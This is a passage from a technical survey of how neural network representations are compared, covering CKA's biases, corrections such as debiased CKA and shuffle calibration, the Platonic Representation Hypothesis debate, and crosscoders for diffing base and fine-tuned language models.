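| All layers different | 85.4% |
| Pictures of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword | 85.3% to 85.7% |

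The match to the pictures was close but not perfect. Davari and colleagues also trained ResNets of two, four and five times the standard width to imitate the heatmap of a thin one. The blocks disappeared from the wide networks' heatmaps, and accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +0.4 percentage points. But in a small vision transformer, making all the layers differ lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

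In a network trained to make all its layers look alike, a group of points from one class had moved far away from the rest. The theorem describes this kind of move, and optimisation produced it even though the training goal did not specify it.

These experiments show that networks with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different heatmaps, but they do not show that ordinary training leads to such differences. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not arise in many applications. They urge the most caution when a researcher does not know or control how a model was trained, as with many downloadable models. The dominant images show that ordinary training can produce at least a milder version of the problem.

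They advise using several measures and stating what kind of similarity each captures. This helps only if the measures fail in different ways. For the two networks above that represent 980 of 1,000 images identically, the Procrustes distance is about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2. That is less extreme than a CKA of 0.09, but it still mainly reflects the other 20 images.

### Similarity inherited from the inputs

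CKA can also be too high. Davari and colleagues compared a classifier trained on correct labels with one trained on random labels and with an untrained network. The early layers of all three had high CKA with one another but were not equally useful for classifying images.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) traced this kind of agreement to the images themselves. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers of any network, even one with random weights. Part of each network's table of similarities therefore comes from the inputs, and CKA treats this shared part as similarity between the networks.

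They demonstrated this on the first layer of an 18-layer ResNet. A trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95. Two networks made by adding large random noise to every weight had a CKA of 0.99. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the two random networks were more alike than the trained network and its fine-tuned version. The demonstration used only 20 images, so chance may also have raised both scores.

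The remedy of Cui and colleagues is a regression. Let K be a network's table of similarities between inputs, and let K⁰ be the same kind of table computed from the raw pixels. They find the number α that makes αK⁰ fit K as closely as possible,

α = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼK⁰ᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ (K⁰ᵢⱼ)²,

and subtract αK⁰ from K. They do the same for the other network, adjust both remainders so that they are valid similarity tables again (by dropping negative eigenvalues), and compute CKA from these. In the demonstration, the score for the random networks fell to 0.43 and the score for the trained and fine-tuned pair to 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

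A larger test compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on different photographs should still have similar early layers, so these pairs should score higher than random networks. The researchers again made the random networks by adding noise to the weights. The table gives the share of the 50 pairs that scored above the range for random networks.

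| Layers, from input to output | CKA | CKA after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Group 2 | 94% | 100% |
| Group 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Group 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Groups 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% |

The correction also mattered for a language model fine-tuned separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences. The researchers expected the model to change more for languages that were easier to tell apart from English. The rank correlation between the similarity of the languages and the similarity of the models before and after fine-tuning was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. The correction made almost no difference in predicting which image classifiers would have similar accuracy on distorted photographs (0.145 against 0.139).

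The regression assumes that the inputs' contribution is a fixed multiple of K⁰ added to everything else in K. This is plausible near the input but less so after many nonlinear layers, and the researchers suggest this may be why the correction did little for deeper layers. When they subtracted the previous layer's table instead of the pixel table, the average detection rate rose from 51% to 62% against one kind of random network but fell from 50% to 45% against the other. Even when the assumption holds, the regression discounts real agreement that follows the pixels, such as when two trained networks both make real use of brightness.

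### Language models with a few huge activations

Nguyen and colleagues worked mainly with large networks trained on small image collections and left language models for later study. Many language models have a close counterpart to dominant images, called massive activations. These are values that often exceed the usual scale by several orders of magnitude. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how they occur on only a few tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. The first token of the text is often one of them.

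Massive activations also persist across layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, they arise in the second transformer block and last until the final feed-forward layer, according to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that their direction stays stable once they form. A long run of layers with the same dominant direction also produced the blocks in image networks.

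How much of the variance they account for depends on the model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, and models of this kind needed only one or two principal components to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in their middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo, the largest activations were only 30 to 40, and explaining that much variance took hundreds of components. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies massive activations as the main cause of this concentration. If two layers share a component that holds 90% of the variance in each, the formula above gives a CKA of at least 0.98, whatever else the layers contain.

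The clearest measurements of the damage concern cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. While testing its method, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged the activations over all the tokens of a text. Almost any two words, even random pairs, had a similarity of about 1.000 because a single early token dominated the average. The paper then excluded the first token. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared how models represent negation in four languages, and found that a few huge coordinates substantially inflated the similarity between languages in two Gemma 3 models. In Qwen and Llama models, removing the largest coordinate changed the average similarity by at most 0.002.

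Unlike cosine similarity, CKA subtracts column means, so it would not always repeat these errors. If each row of the table is the average over one text, and the first token adds the same large vector to every row, this subtraction removes it. If the texts differ in length, averaging dilutes that vector by different amounts, and CKA may largely reflect text length. If every token has its own row, the rows for first tokens can dominate the comparison, as the blue images did.

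Small decisions about the input can change the result of a comparison. Many models expect a special marker at the start of a text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that leaving it out eliminated massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models and made them much smaller in three Gemma 3 models. It also made the models worse at predicting text, so omitting the marker is not a neutral way to remove massive activations before comparing models.

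Some researchers now remove the most variable coordinates before comparing networks. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how changes to a text affect a model's layers, drops the five with the highest variance before computing CKA, and cites Davari and colleagues as the reason. This assumes that the excess variance lies in a few coordinates and that they hold nothing of interest. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. In the last layer of many language models, some coordinates have extreme values on most inputs, not just on a few tokens, and they help the model predict frequent words. A comparison that leaves out these coordinates would miss a real difference in how two models use them to predict those words.

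Other work still interprets high CKA between late layers much as researchers did in 2020. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), for instance, treats it as evidence that those layers refine their features little, but notes that it does not prove the layers leave their input unchanged. Recomputing the score without the inputs that have the largest activations would show whether the similarity extends to the other inputs.

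## How width and depth raise similarity scores by chance, 2024 to 2026

Larger networks also get higher similarity scores by chance, because the chance level of CKA rises with layer width and deeper networks have more layers to search for the best match. This became important in 2024, when researchers began to cite rising similarity scores as evidence that larger models converge on one representation of the world.

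### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are becoming more alike, even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or one from images and the other from text. They believe the networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data, which they named after Plato's ideal reality. Their main argument is that few representations suit many tasks at once, so general-purpose models have fewer to choose from. They add that larger models are better at finding the best representation, and that deep networks favour simple ones.

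They measured similarity by mutual nearest neighbours. For each input i, one lists the k inputs that network A represents most similarly, N_A(i), and does the same for network B. The score is the average share of the list that the two networks have in common:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

The score depends only on which items are in the lists, so the distances can differ between the networks and the score can still be 1. To compare vision with language, the researchers used captioned images from Wikipedia, giving each image to the vision model and its caption to the language model.

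Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark were more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely, but the highest score between language and vision was 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference still to be explained.

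Their hypothesis requires large models to be more alike than small ones, so a method that gives large models higher scores by chance could produce the same trend.

### The chance level of CKA

Suppose two networks have p units each, and their activations on n inputs, X and Y, are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA compares the input-by-input tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Each diagonal entry is the similarity of an input with itself, a sum of p squares that is close to p. Every other entry is a sum of p random products and has mean 0 and variance p. The squared entries of each table therefore add up to about np² + n²p, where the first term comes from the diagonal.

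CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by this total. The diagonal contributes np², because its entries are close to p in both tables. The other products are positive as often as negative, so they cancel on average. This gives

CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p).

Subtracting the column means hardly changes the result. For layers of different widths p and q, the same steps give √(pq / ((n + p)(n + q))).

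| Units in each layer | Chance level with 1,024 inputs | Chance level with 10,240 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks of width 256 score 0.2 by chance, and two of width 4,096 score 0.8. A researcher who compared these scores would wrongly conclude that the wide networks are far more alike. Reducing the chance score to 0.05 at width 4,096 would take about 78,000 inputs.

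Chance also raises the scores of networks that really are related. For normal data of this kind, the measured score is about c + (1 − c)t, where c is the chance level and t is the CKA one would measure with unlimited inputs. If t is 0.25 for both pairs, the narrow networks (c = 0.2) score 0.40 and the wide ones (c = 0.8) score 0.85. Gröger and colleagues proved that if the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, CKA approaches 1 even when the networks share only a weak signal.

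In real layers, variance is usually spread unevenly across directions. The participation ratio D then replaces p, and the chance level becomes about D/(n + D). A layer with 4,096 units but a D of 50 has a chance level of only 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. Layers of equal width can therefore have very different chance levels.

### Debiased CKA

Since the error comes from the diagonal, the natural remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Let K and L be the two tables before centering, K̊ and L̊ the same tables with zeros on the diagonal, and **1** a column of ones. Debiased CKA uses

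H(K, L) = [tr(K̊L̊) + (**1**ᵀK̊**1**)(**1**ᵀL̊**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̊L̊**1** / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

and divides H(K, L) by √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). The first term adds up the products for pairs of different inputs. The other two terms do the centering without bringing the diagonal back. For unrelated networks the score is close to zero on average, and it can be slightly negative.

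Kornblith and colleagues had added this debiased version to an update of their 2019 paper, but some researchers kept using ordinary CKA. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns (the formula above predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71), while debiased CKA correctly indicated no similarity.

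They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same photographs. The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields. Such experiments typically have few images and many measurements per image. Ordinary CKA was high even when the researchers replaced the recordings with random numbers. When they shuffled the recordings, pairing each with the wrong photograph, the scores fell slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was zero for random numbers and shuffled recordings. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still zero for MEG, so the apparent match between the classifiers and the MEG recordings did not depend on the photographs.

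Debiased CKA corrects for using a limited sample of inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that it is too low when researchers also record only a sample of the units. It then equals, on average, the true CKA multiplied by roughly

1 / √((1 + (D₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (D₂ − 1)/Q₂)),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded units and D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. If two populations match perfectly and each has a participation ratio of 300, recording 200 units from each gives a debiased CKA of 0.40. Recording 50 units from each gives 0.14. Two comparisons with the same true similarity could therefore differ only because of the number of units recorded.

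The problem arises in the denominator, which multiplies each table by itself and so counts the same sampled units twice. Chun and colleagues built an estimator that removes these repeated terms too. It is mainly useful for brain recordings, because electrodes reach only a small fraction of the neurons. Researchers comparing two artificial layers can usually record every unit, so they need the extra correction only when they use a subset to draw conclusions about a larger population.

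The two corrections can give very different scores. When Gröger and colleagues simulated layers with a shared signal and independent noise, Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum at every width, far above debiased CKA. This is probably because independent noise averages out in an unlimited population of units, leaving only the shared signal. Debiased CKA describes only the recorded units, including their noise.

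### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 2-layer models have 4 such pairs, and two 128-layer models have 16,384. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 16,384 about four. Gröger and colleagues proved that this effect grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, even when the scores are correlated. In their simulations of unrelated networks, the highest CKA score rose as they added layers.

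For independent normal data, choosing the best-matching pair of layers raises scores much less than width does. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA scores for layers of the same width vary by only about 0.001, so choosing the best of 16,384 pairs adds less than 0.01. Searching distorts results more when some layers have a higher chance level than others, because it then tends to select those layers.

Unrelated networks of any width are expected to have low mutual nearest-neighbour scores. With n inputs, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other network's list, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1). With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.0098. If the inputs' scores vary independently, even the best of 16,384 layer pairs would typically reach only about 0.014, far below the 0.16 that Huh and colleagues reported.

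### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with one procedure, which works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. They first score all pairs of layers and record the highest score, T. They then shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, score all pairs again and record the highest score of that run. After 200 to 500 shuffles, they find the threshold τ that roughly 5% of the recorded scores exceed. The calibrated score is

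max(0, (T − τ) / (1 − τ)).

It is zero when the models are no more similar than chance would allow, and 1 when the original score is 1.

Every layer of the shuffled model must receive the same new order. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, and shuffling them separately would destroy that resemblance and change how high the best chance score tends to be. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the highest result doesn't work either, because scores calibrated that way still rose with the number of layers in the simulations.

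In the example with a true similarity of 0.25, the threshold is close to the chance level because chance scores vary little. The calibrated score is 0.25 for both the narrow networks, (0.40 − 0.20)/0.80, and the wide ones, (0.85 − 0.80)/0.20. In simulations, calibrated CKA agreed closely with debiased CKA.

### Which trends survived

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison between vision and language using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images and 204 pairs of models (12 language models and 17 vision models). Layer widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For each measure, they correlated the language models' ability with their similarity to the vision models.

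| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (one family of vision models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The measures that use the similarities between all inputs lost about half or more of their correlation with ability, while nearest-neighbour measures kept almost all of theirs. Debiased CKA already corrects for width, but its correlation was still 0.65 until the researchers also calibrated the search over layers. The search therefore seems to matter more in real models than the calculation for independent normal data suggests.

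A correlation of 0.45 is weaker but not zero. All 204 pairs reuse the same 12 language models, so they provide less evidence for or against a trend than 204 independent pairs would. After calibration, every pair of vision and language models was still more similar than expected by chance, by both CKA and nearest neighbours, but most of the evidence that overall similarity increases with scale disappeared.

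The agreement on neighbours did not extend to exact distances. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs produced raw scores near 1, but calibration reduced them to near zero. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed that networks converge on which inputs are near one another, not on how near they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of video models with language models gave a similar result, although similarity rose with the language model's ability only for the larger video models.

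Much of the original evidence survives this correction, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on nearest neighbours. The correction has more effect on the conclusions that researchers drew from CKA and similar measures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues had reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA, even among models of the same kind. This can be consistent with a correlation of 0.86, because a correlation can be high even when the scores rise only slightly.

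### What shuffling cannot establish

Shuffling tests whether two networks are related at all, not whether two pairs of networks are equally similar. If a pair of small networks and a pair of large networks both score above their thresholds, the networks within each pair are related, but the difference between the pairs' calibrated scores may still come from the choice of inputs or the training seed. Only new input samples and new training runs can test this. Calibration gave equal scores to equally similar pairs in the example above, but the mathematical guarantee covers only false positives for unrelated networks.

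The procedure also assumes that any input could equally well have been paired with any other. This fails if, for example, the sample contains ten frames from each of 100 videos, because frames from one video resemble one another. In that case, a researcher should keep each video's frames together when shuffling. Shuffling also destroys every link between the two tables, so a calibrated score still includes similarity between the networks that comes directly from the inputs. Cui and colleagues removed this similarity by regression.

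### Finer neighbourhoods and wider structure

In a sample of 1,024 inputs, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, but they may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues tested whether the agreement holds when closer neighbours are available. They kept the original 1,024 images as queries but searched for neighbours in collections of up to 15 million.

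| Neighbours counted | Score with 1,024 images | Score with 15 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The larger collection makes the test stricter, but that alone doesn't explain the fall in scores between vision and language models, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Scores between vision and language models stayed stable only when the researchers counted the closest 1% of the collection, whatever its size. With a million images, the trend with language ability appeared when they counted the closest 1% but not when they counted 10 neighbours.

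Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found is also coarse. Calibration could not have revealed this, because it corrects for chance but not for a sample too sparse to contain close neighbours.

Their results also help explain why measures disagree. On photographs with 500-word captions, CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of CKA between vision models. For RSA, which depends on the full ranking of distances, the figure was only 51% to 58%. Three principal components accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA, so it mostly measured the broad arrangement that the models share.

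Huh and colleagues had anticipated that captions could limit the similarity because they leave out much of what an image contains, and in their tests more detailed captions raised the scores. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this but found that the gains stopped at captions of 100 to 250 words, when scores were still well below those between two vision models. They also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. When they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the trend fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity scores less accurately than the newer models' average did. On two tests closer to text prediction, the trend partly continued.

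In a September reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued the opposite, that the Aristotelian version is too narrow. They pointed out that nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, which links all n inputs through n − 1 connections with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of connections that appear in both trees. For unrelated networks it would be about 2/n, or 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

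They used the same number of images and model pairs and the same calibration as Gröger and colleagues. The overlap between trees generally increased with model size, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score across the 204 pairs was 0.968. They then required shared connections to have similar lengths too, weighting each one by exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)|/τ), where d_A and d_B are its rescaled distances in the two networks. A smaller τ penalises differences more heavily. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01.

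At τ = 0.1, nearest neighbours kept 39% of their original score and spanning trees 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a smaller τ lowers every weight. The increase with model size also weakened for both local and global measures, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that whether a measure requires distances to agree matters more than whether it is local or global.

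*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) weakens the claim about global structure. It found that the overlap between spanning trees mostly repeats the overlap between single nearest neighbours. This is partly because, when no distances are tied, a minimum spanning tree always connects each input to its nearest neighbour, and these connections make up at least half of the tree. The remaining connections overlapped more than chance would predict, but the paper did not establish a trend with model size.

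### Debiased scores in recent work

Isola and Cheung, two of the researchers who proposed the original hypothesis, now use debiased CKA. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) uses it to compare language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images. The researchers asked a language model to imagine the scene in each caption. Averaging its activations over the text it generated gave a debiased CKA of 0.410 with the vision model, compared with 0.184 for averaging over the prompt. They also shuffled the image–text pairs as a control, and identified averaging as a possible confounder when the representations are unrelated.

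Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, also cites the debiased estimator as a correction for CKA's upward bias, and adds controls with random networks and shuffled pairs. The study compared networks before and after rescaling their units in a way that left their outputs exactly unchanged. None of the eight measures that returned a value scored the two versions as equivalent. Ordinary CCA and PWCCA would have, because of the invariance for which Kornblith and colleagues had rejected them.

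## Crosscoders and the first counts of exclusive features, 2024 to early 2025

A similarity score can show that fine-tuning changed a layer, but not which features it added or removed. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary of features from two models. When they applied it to a language model before and after fine-tuning, most of the dictionary's latents belonged to both versions and a few thousand seemed to belong to only one. By early 2025, other researchers at Anthropic had noticed odd properties in these exclusive latents and traced one of the properties to the dictionary's limited size.

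### One dictionary, two decoders

A crosscoder learns one set of latents shared by both models, so it needs no matching step. If a researcher instead trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model and looked for latents without a counterpart, some would be unmatched only because the two training runs used different random seeds.

Let A be the base model and B the fine-tuned one. The researcher runs the same text through both and records, for every token, the activation vectors hᴬ and hᴮ at the same layer. The encoder combines the two vectors into one strength for each latent i:

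zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ·hᴬ + eᵢᴮ·hᴮ + bᵢ),

where eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ are encoder weights and bᵢ is a constant. Two decoders then rebuild the two vectors from the same strengths:

ĥᴬ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢᴬ + cᴬ and ĥᴮ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢᴮ + cᴮ.

Each latent therefore has one strength per token and two directions, which can differ in length and orientation. A latent stands for the same concept in both models if the concept is present on the same tokens, even when the models represent it along different directions. If only the fine-tuned model has the concept, the base model's direction dᵢᴬ should be close to zero, because adding anything to the base model's reconstruction on those tokens would increase the error.

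Training minimises the average of

‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the L1 penalty, in which each latent's strength is multiplied by the sum of its two decoder norms. Single-model autoencoders usually hold their directions at length one, so that training can't lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A crosscoder can't fix the lengths, because they show which model uses the latent. Multiplying by the norms serves the same purpose, since halving a strength and doubling both directions leaves the penalty unchanged.

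### Why the penalty adds the two norms

Lindsey and colleagues could have joined the two directions into one long vector and used its length, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²), in the penalty, as an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activations would. This penalty differs most from theirs when a latent's direction is short in one model. Suppose the direction has norm 1 in the fine-tuned model and r in the base model. The table shows how much each penalty falls, per unit of the latent's strength and per unit of length removed, when training shortens the base direction slightly.

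| Base norm r | Sum of the norms | Length of the joined vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

If the penalty uses the length of the joined vector, its pressure to shorten the base direction weakens as that direction shrinks, so a small remainder can survive. If the penalty uses the sum of the two lengths, the pressure stays constant. Training then shortens the base direction to almost nothing unless the direction reduces the base model's reconstruction error enough to offset the penalty.

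Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum to find features specific to one model and to compare the loss with that of separate autoencoders. They note that when neither aim matters, the joined version gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) confirm that the sum, unlike the joined version, leads to exclusive latents.

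The number of exclusive latents thus depends partly on the penalty chosen for the loss function. That choice is reasonable if the penalty only makes real differences easier to see, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) later showed that it can also make a shared concept look exclusive, either by shrinking a direction the base model uses or by splitting one concept into two latents.

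### Two definitions of the relative norm

Decoder norms rarely reach exactly zero, so researchers need a cut-off below which a latent counts as absent. They apply it to the relative norm, which compares a latent's two decoder norms on a scale from 0 to 1. Two definitions are in use. Minder and colleagues divide by the larger norm:

Δ = ½(1 + (‖dᴮ‖ − ‖dᴬ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖)).

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides by the sum, a definition it credits to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues:

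R = ‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖).

Δ and R are both 0 for a latent that only model A uses, 0.5 for equal norms and 1 for a latent that only model B uses, but they differ in between. If model B has the longer direction and r is the ratio of the shorter norm to the longer, then Δ = 1 − r/2 and R = 1/(1 + r).

| Base norm as a share of the fine-tuned norm | Δ (larger norm) | R (sum) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
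| 11% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A cut-off of 0.9 therefore accepts latents with a base norm of up to 20% of the fine-tuned norm under one definition, but only 11% under the other. The cut-offs also vary. Minder and colleagues require a Δ of at least 0.9, while Mishra-Sharma and colleagues require a relative norm above 0.95, which allows a base norm of up to about 5% if they divide by the sum of the norms. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) count every latent with a Δ above 0.7 as exclusive, even though its norm in the other model can be nearly 60% as large.

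The choice of definition can change the result of a whole comparison. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* took the 500 latents that leaned most towards each model in a crosscoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. By the sum definition, their average relative norm was 0.89 on the Llama side and 0.83 on the Qwen side, so latents with these averages would fail a cut-off of 0.9. Under the other definition, the same latents have a Δ of 0.94 and 0.90, so they would pass.

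The relative norm also depends on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are 10% larger throughout, a latent that both models use equally has a Δ of 0.55 instead of 0.5. Minder and colleagues saw this shift in their Gemma 2 histogram because the chat model had larger activations. Rescaling both models' activations to the same typical length before training removes this effect, but a single scaling factor cannot correct for scale changes that affect only some features.

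### Three groups in Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemma 2

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and its base model. The histogram of relative norms had three clear groups of latents: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, or less than 0.5% of the dictionary. This fits the expectation that fine-tuning leaves most of a model unchanged.

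Almost all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, which supports the idea that each represents the same concept in both. A few thousand had unrelated or opposed directions. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. If so, these latents mark real differences that a list of exclusive latents leaves out, and they may be nearly as numerous as the exclusive latents in one of the models.

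Some exclusive latents had a clear meaning. Several of those exclusive to the base model responded to conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, such as dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But the researchers had chosen these examples because they were interesting, and said most exclusive latents were not readily interpretable. An uninterpretable latent may reflect a real but obscure change or an error of the method, and both fall in the same group in the histogram.

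Other researchers could not examine Claude's activations, so Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from conversations. An average of 81 latents were active on each token, and the crosscoder explained about 77% of the variance in each model. Any difference in the remaining 23% cannot appear in the dictionary.

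The same three groups of latents appeared again, and most shared latents had aligned directions. The latents exclusive to the base model were often hard to interpret at a glance. One of the clearer ones seemed to respond when an assistant begins its answer, and one exclusive to the chat model seemed to respond at the end of an instruction. Unlike in Claude, the two models had very different numbers of exclusive latents. Kissane and colleagues did not know whether this difference came from Gemma itself or from their training setup.

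Minder and colleagues later counted the latents in this crosscoder again and trained a larger one on the same layer of the same two models.

| Crosscoder | Latents | Exclusive to base model | Exclusive to fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | about 60 | about 225 |
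| The same crosscoder, counted by Minder and colleagues | 16,384 | 98 | 265 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 |

The second and third rows describe the same dictionary, so the difference between them probably comes from the definition or cut-off. The difference is larger in the last two rows, where one dictionary had 4.5 times as many latents as the other and twelve times as many latents exclusive to the chat model.

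The two crosscoders differed in chat format as well as dictionary size. Gemma's official chat format marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens. Kissane and colleagues left these tokens out because they often disrupt the base model, and labelled the speakers in plain text instead. Minder and colleagues kept them, and many of their chat-exclusive latents are active mainly on these tokens. They suggest that the earlier crosscoder's format and smaller dictionary could both explain why it had fewer chat-exclusive latents. A count of exclusive latents depends on the dictionary and data set as well as the two models, so it cannot show by itself how much fine-tuning changed the model.

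### Why exclusive latents activate so often

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined the exclusive latents more closely. They compared a base model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, but smaller, with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some had a clear meaning, but many were active in contexts that seemed to have nothing in common, which made them of little use for finding out what fine-tuning had changed.

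To look for the cause, they built a toy model with known features. They generated artificial activations for two imaginary networks by adding up feature directions, some present in both networks and some in only one, and trained crosscoders on these activations. The crosscoders reproduced the three groups in the histogram, but exclusive latents were highly active in only one of two settings.

| | Crowded dictionary | Roomy dictionary |
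|---|---|---|
| True features in both networks | 500 | 300 |
| True features in only one network | 100 for each | 75 for each |
| Total true features | 700 | 450 |
| Latents in the crosscoder | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Latents per true feature | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Exclusive latents more active than shared ones? | Yes | No |

They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose that each time a latent is active, it reduces the reconstruction error of one model by g and adds c to the penalty. For a shared latent, both numbers double, so the net benefit is 2(g − c), compared with g − c for an exclusive latent. If the dictionary has room for every feature, this makes no difference, because both kinds are worth including whenever g is larger than c. If space is short, training tends to keep the latents with the largest total benefit. An exclusive feature must then occur on twice as many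 tokens as a shared one to provide the same total benefit. Alternatively, one exclusive latent can cover several rare features, which makes it active more often and in unrelated contexts.

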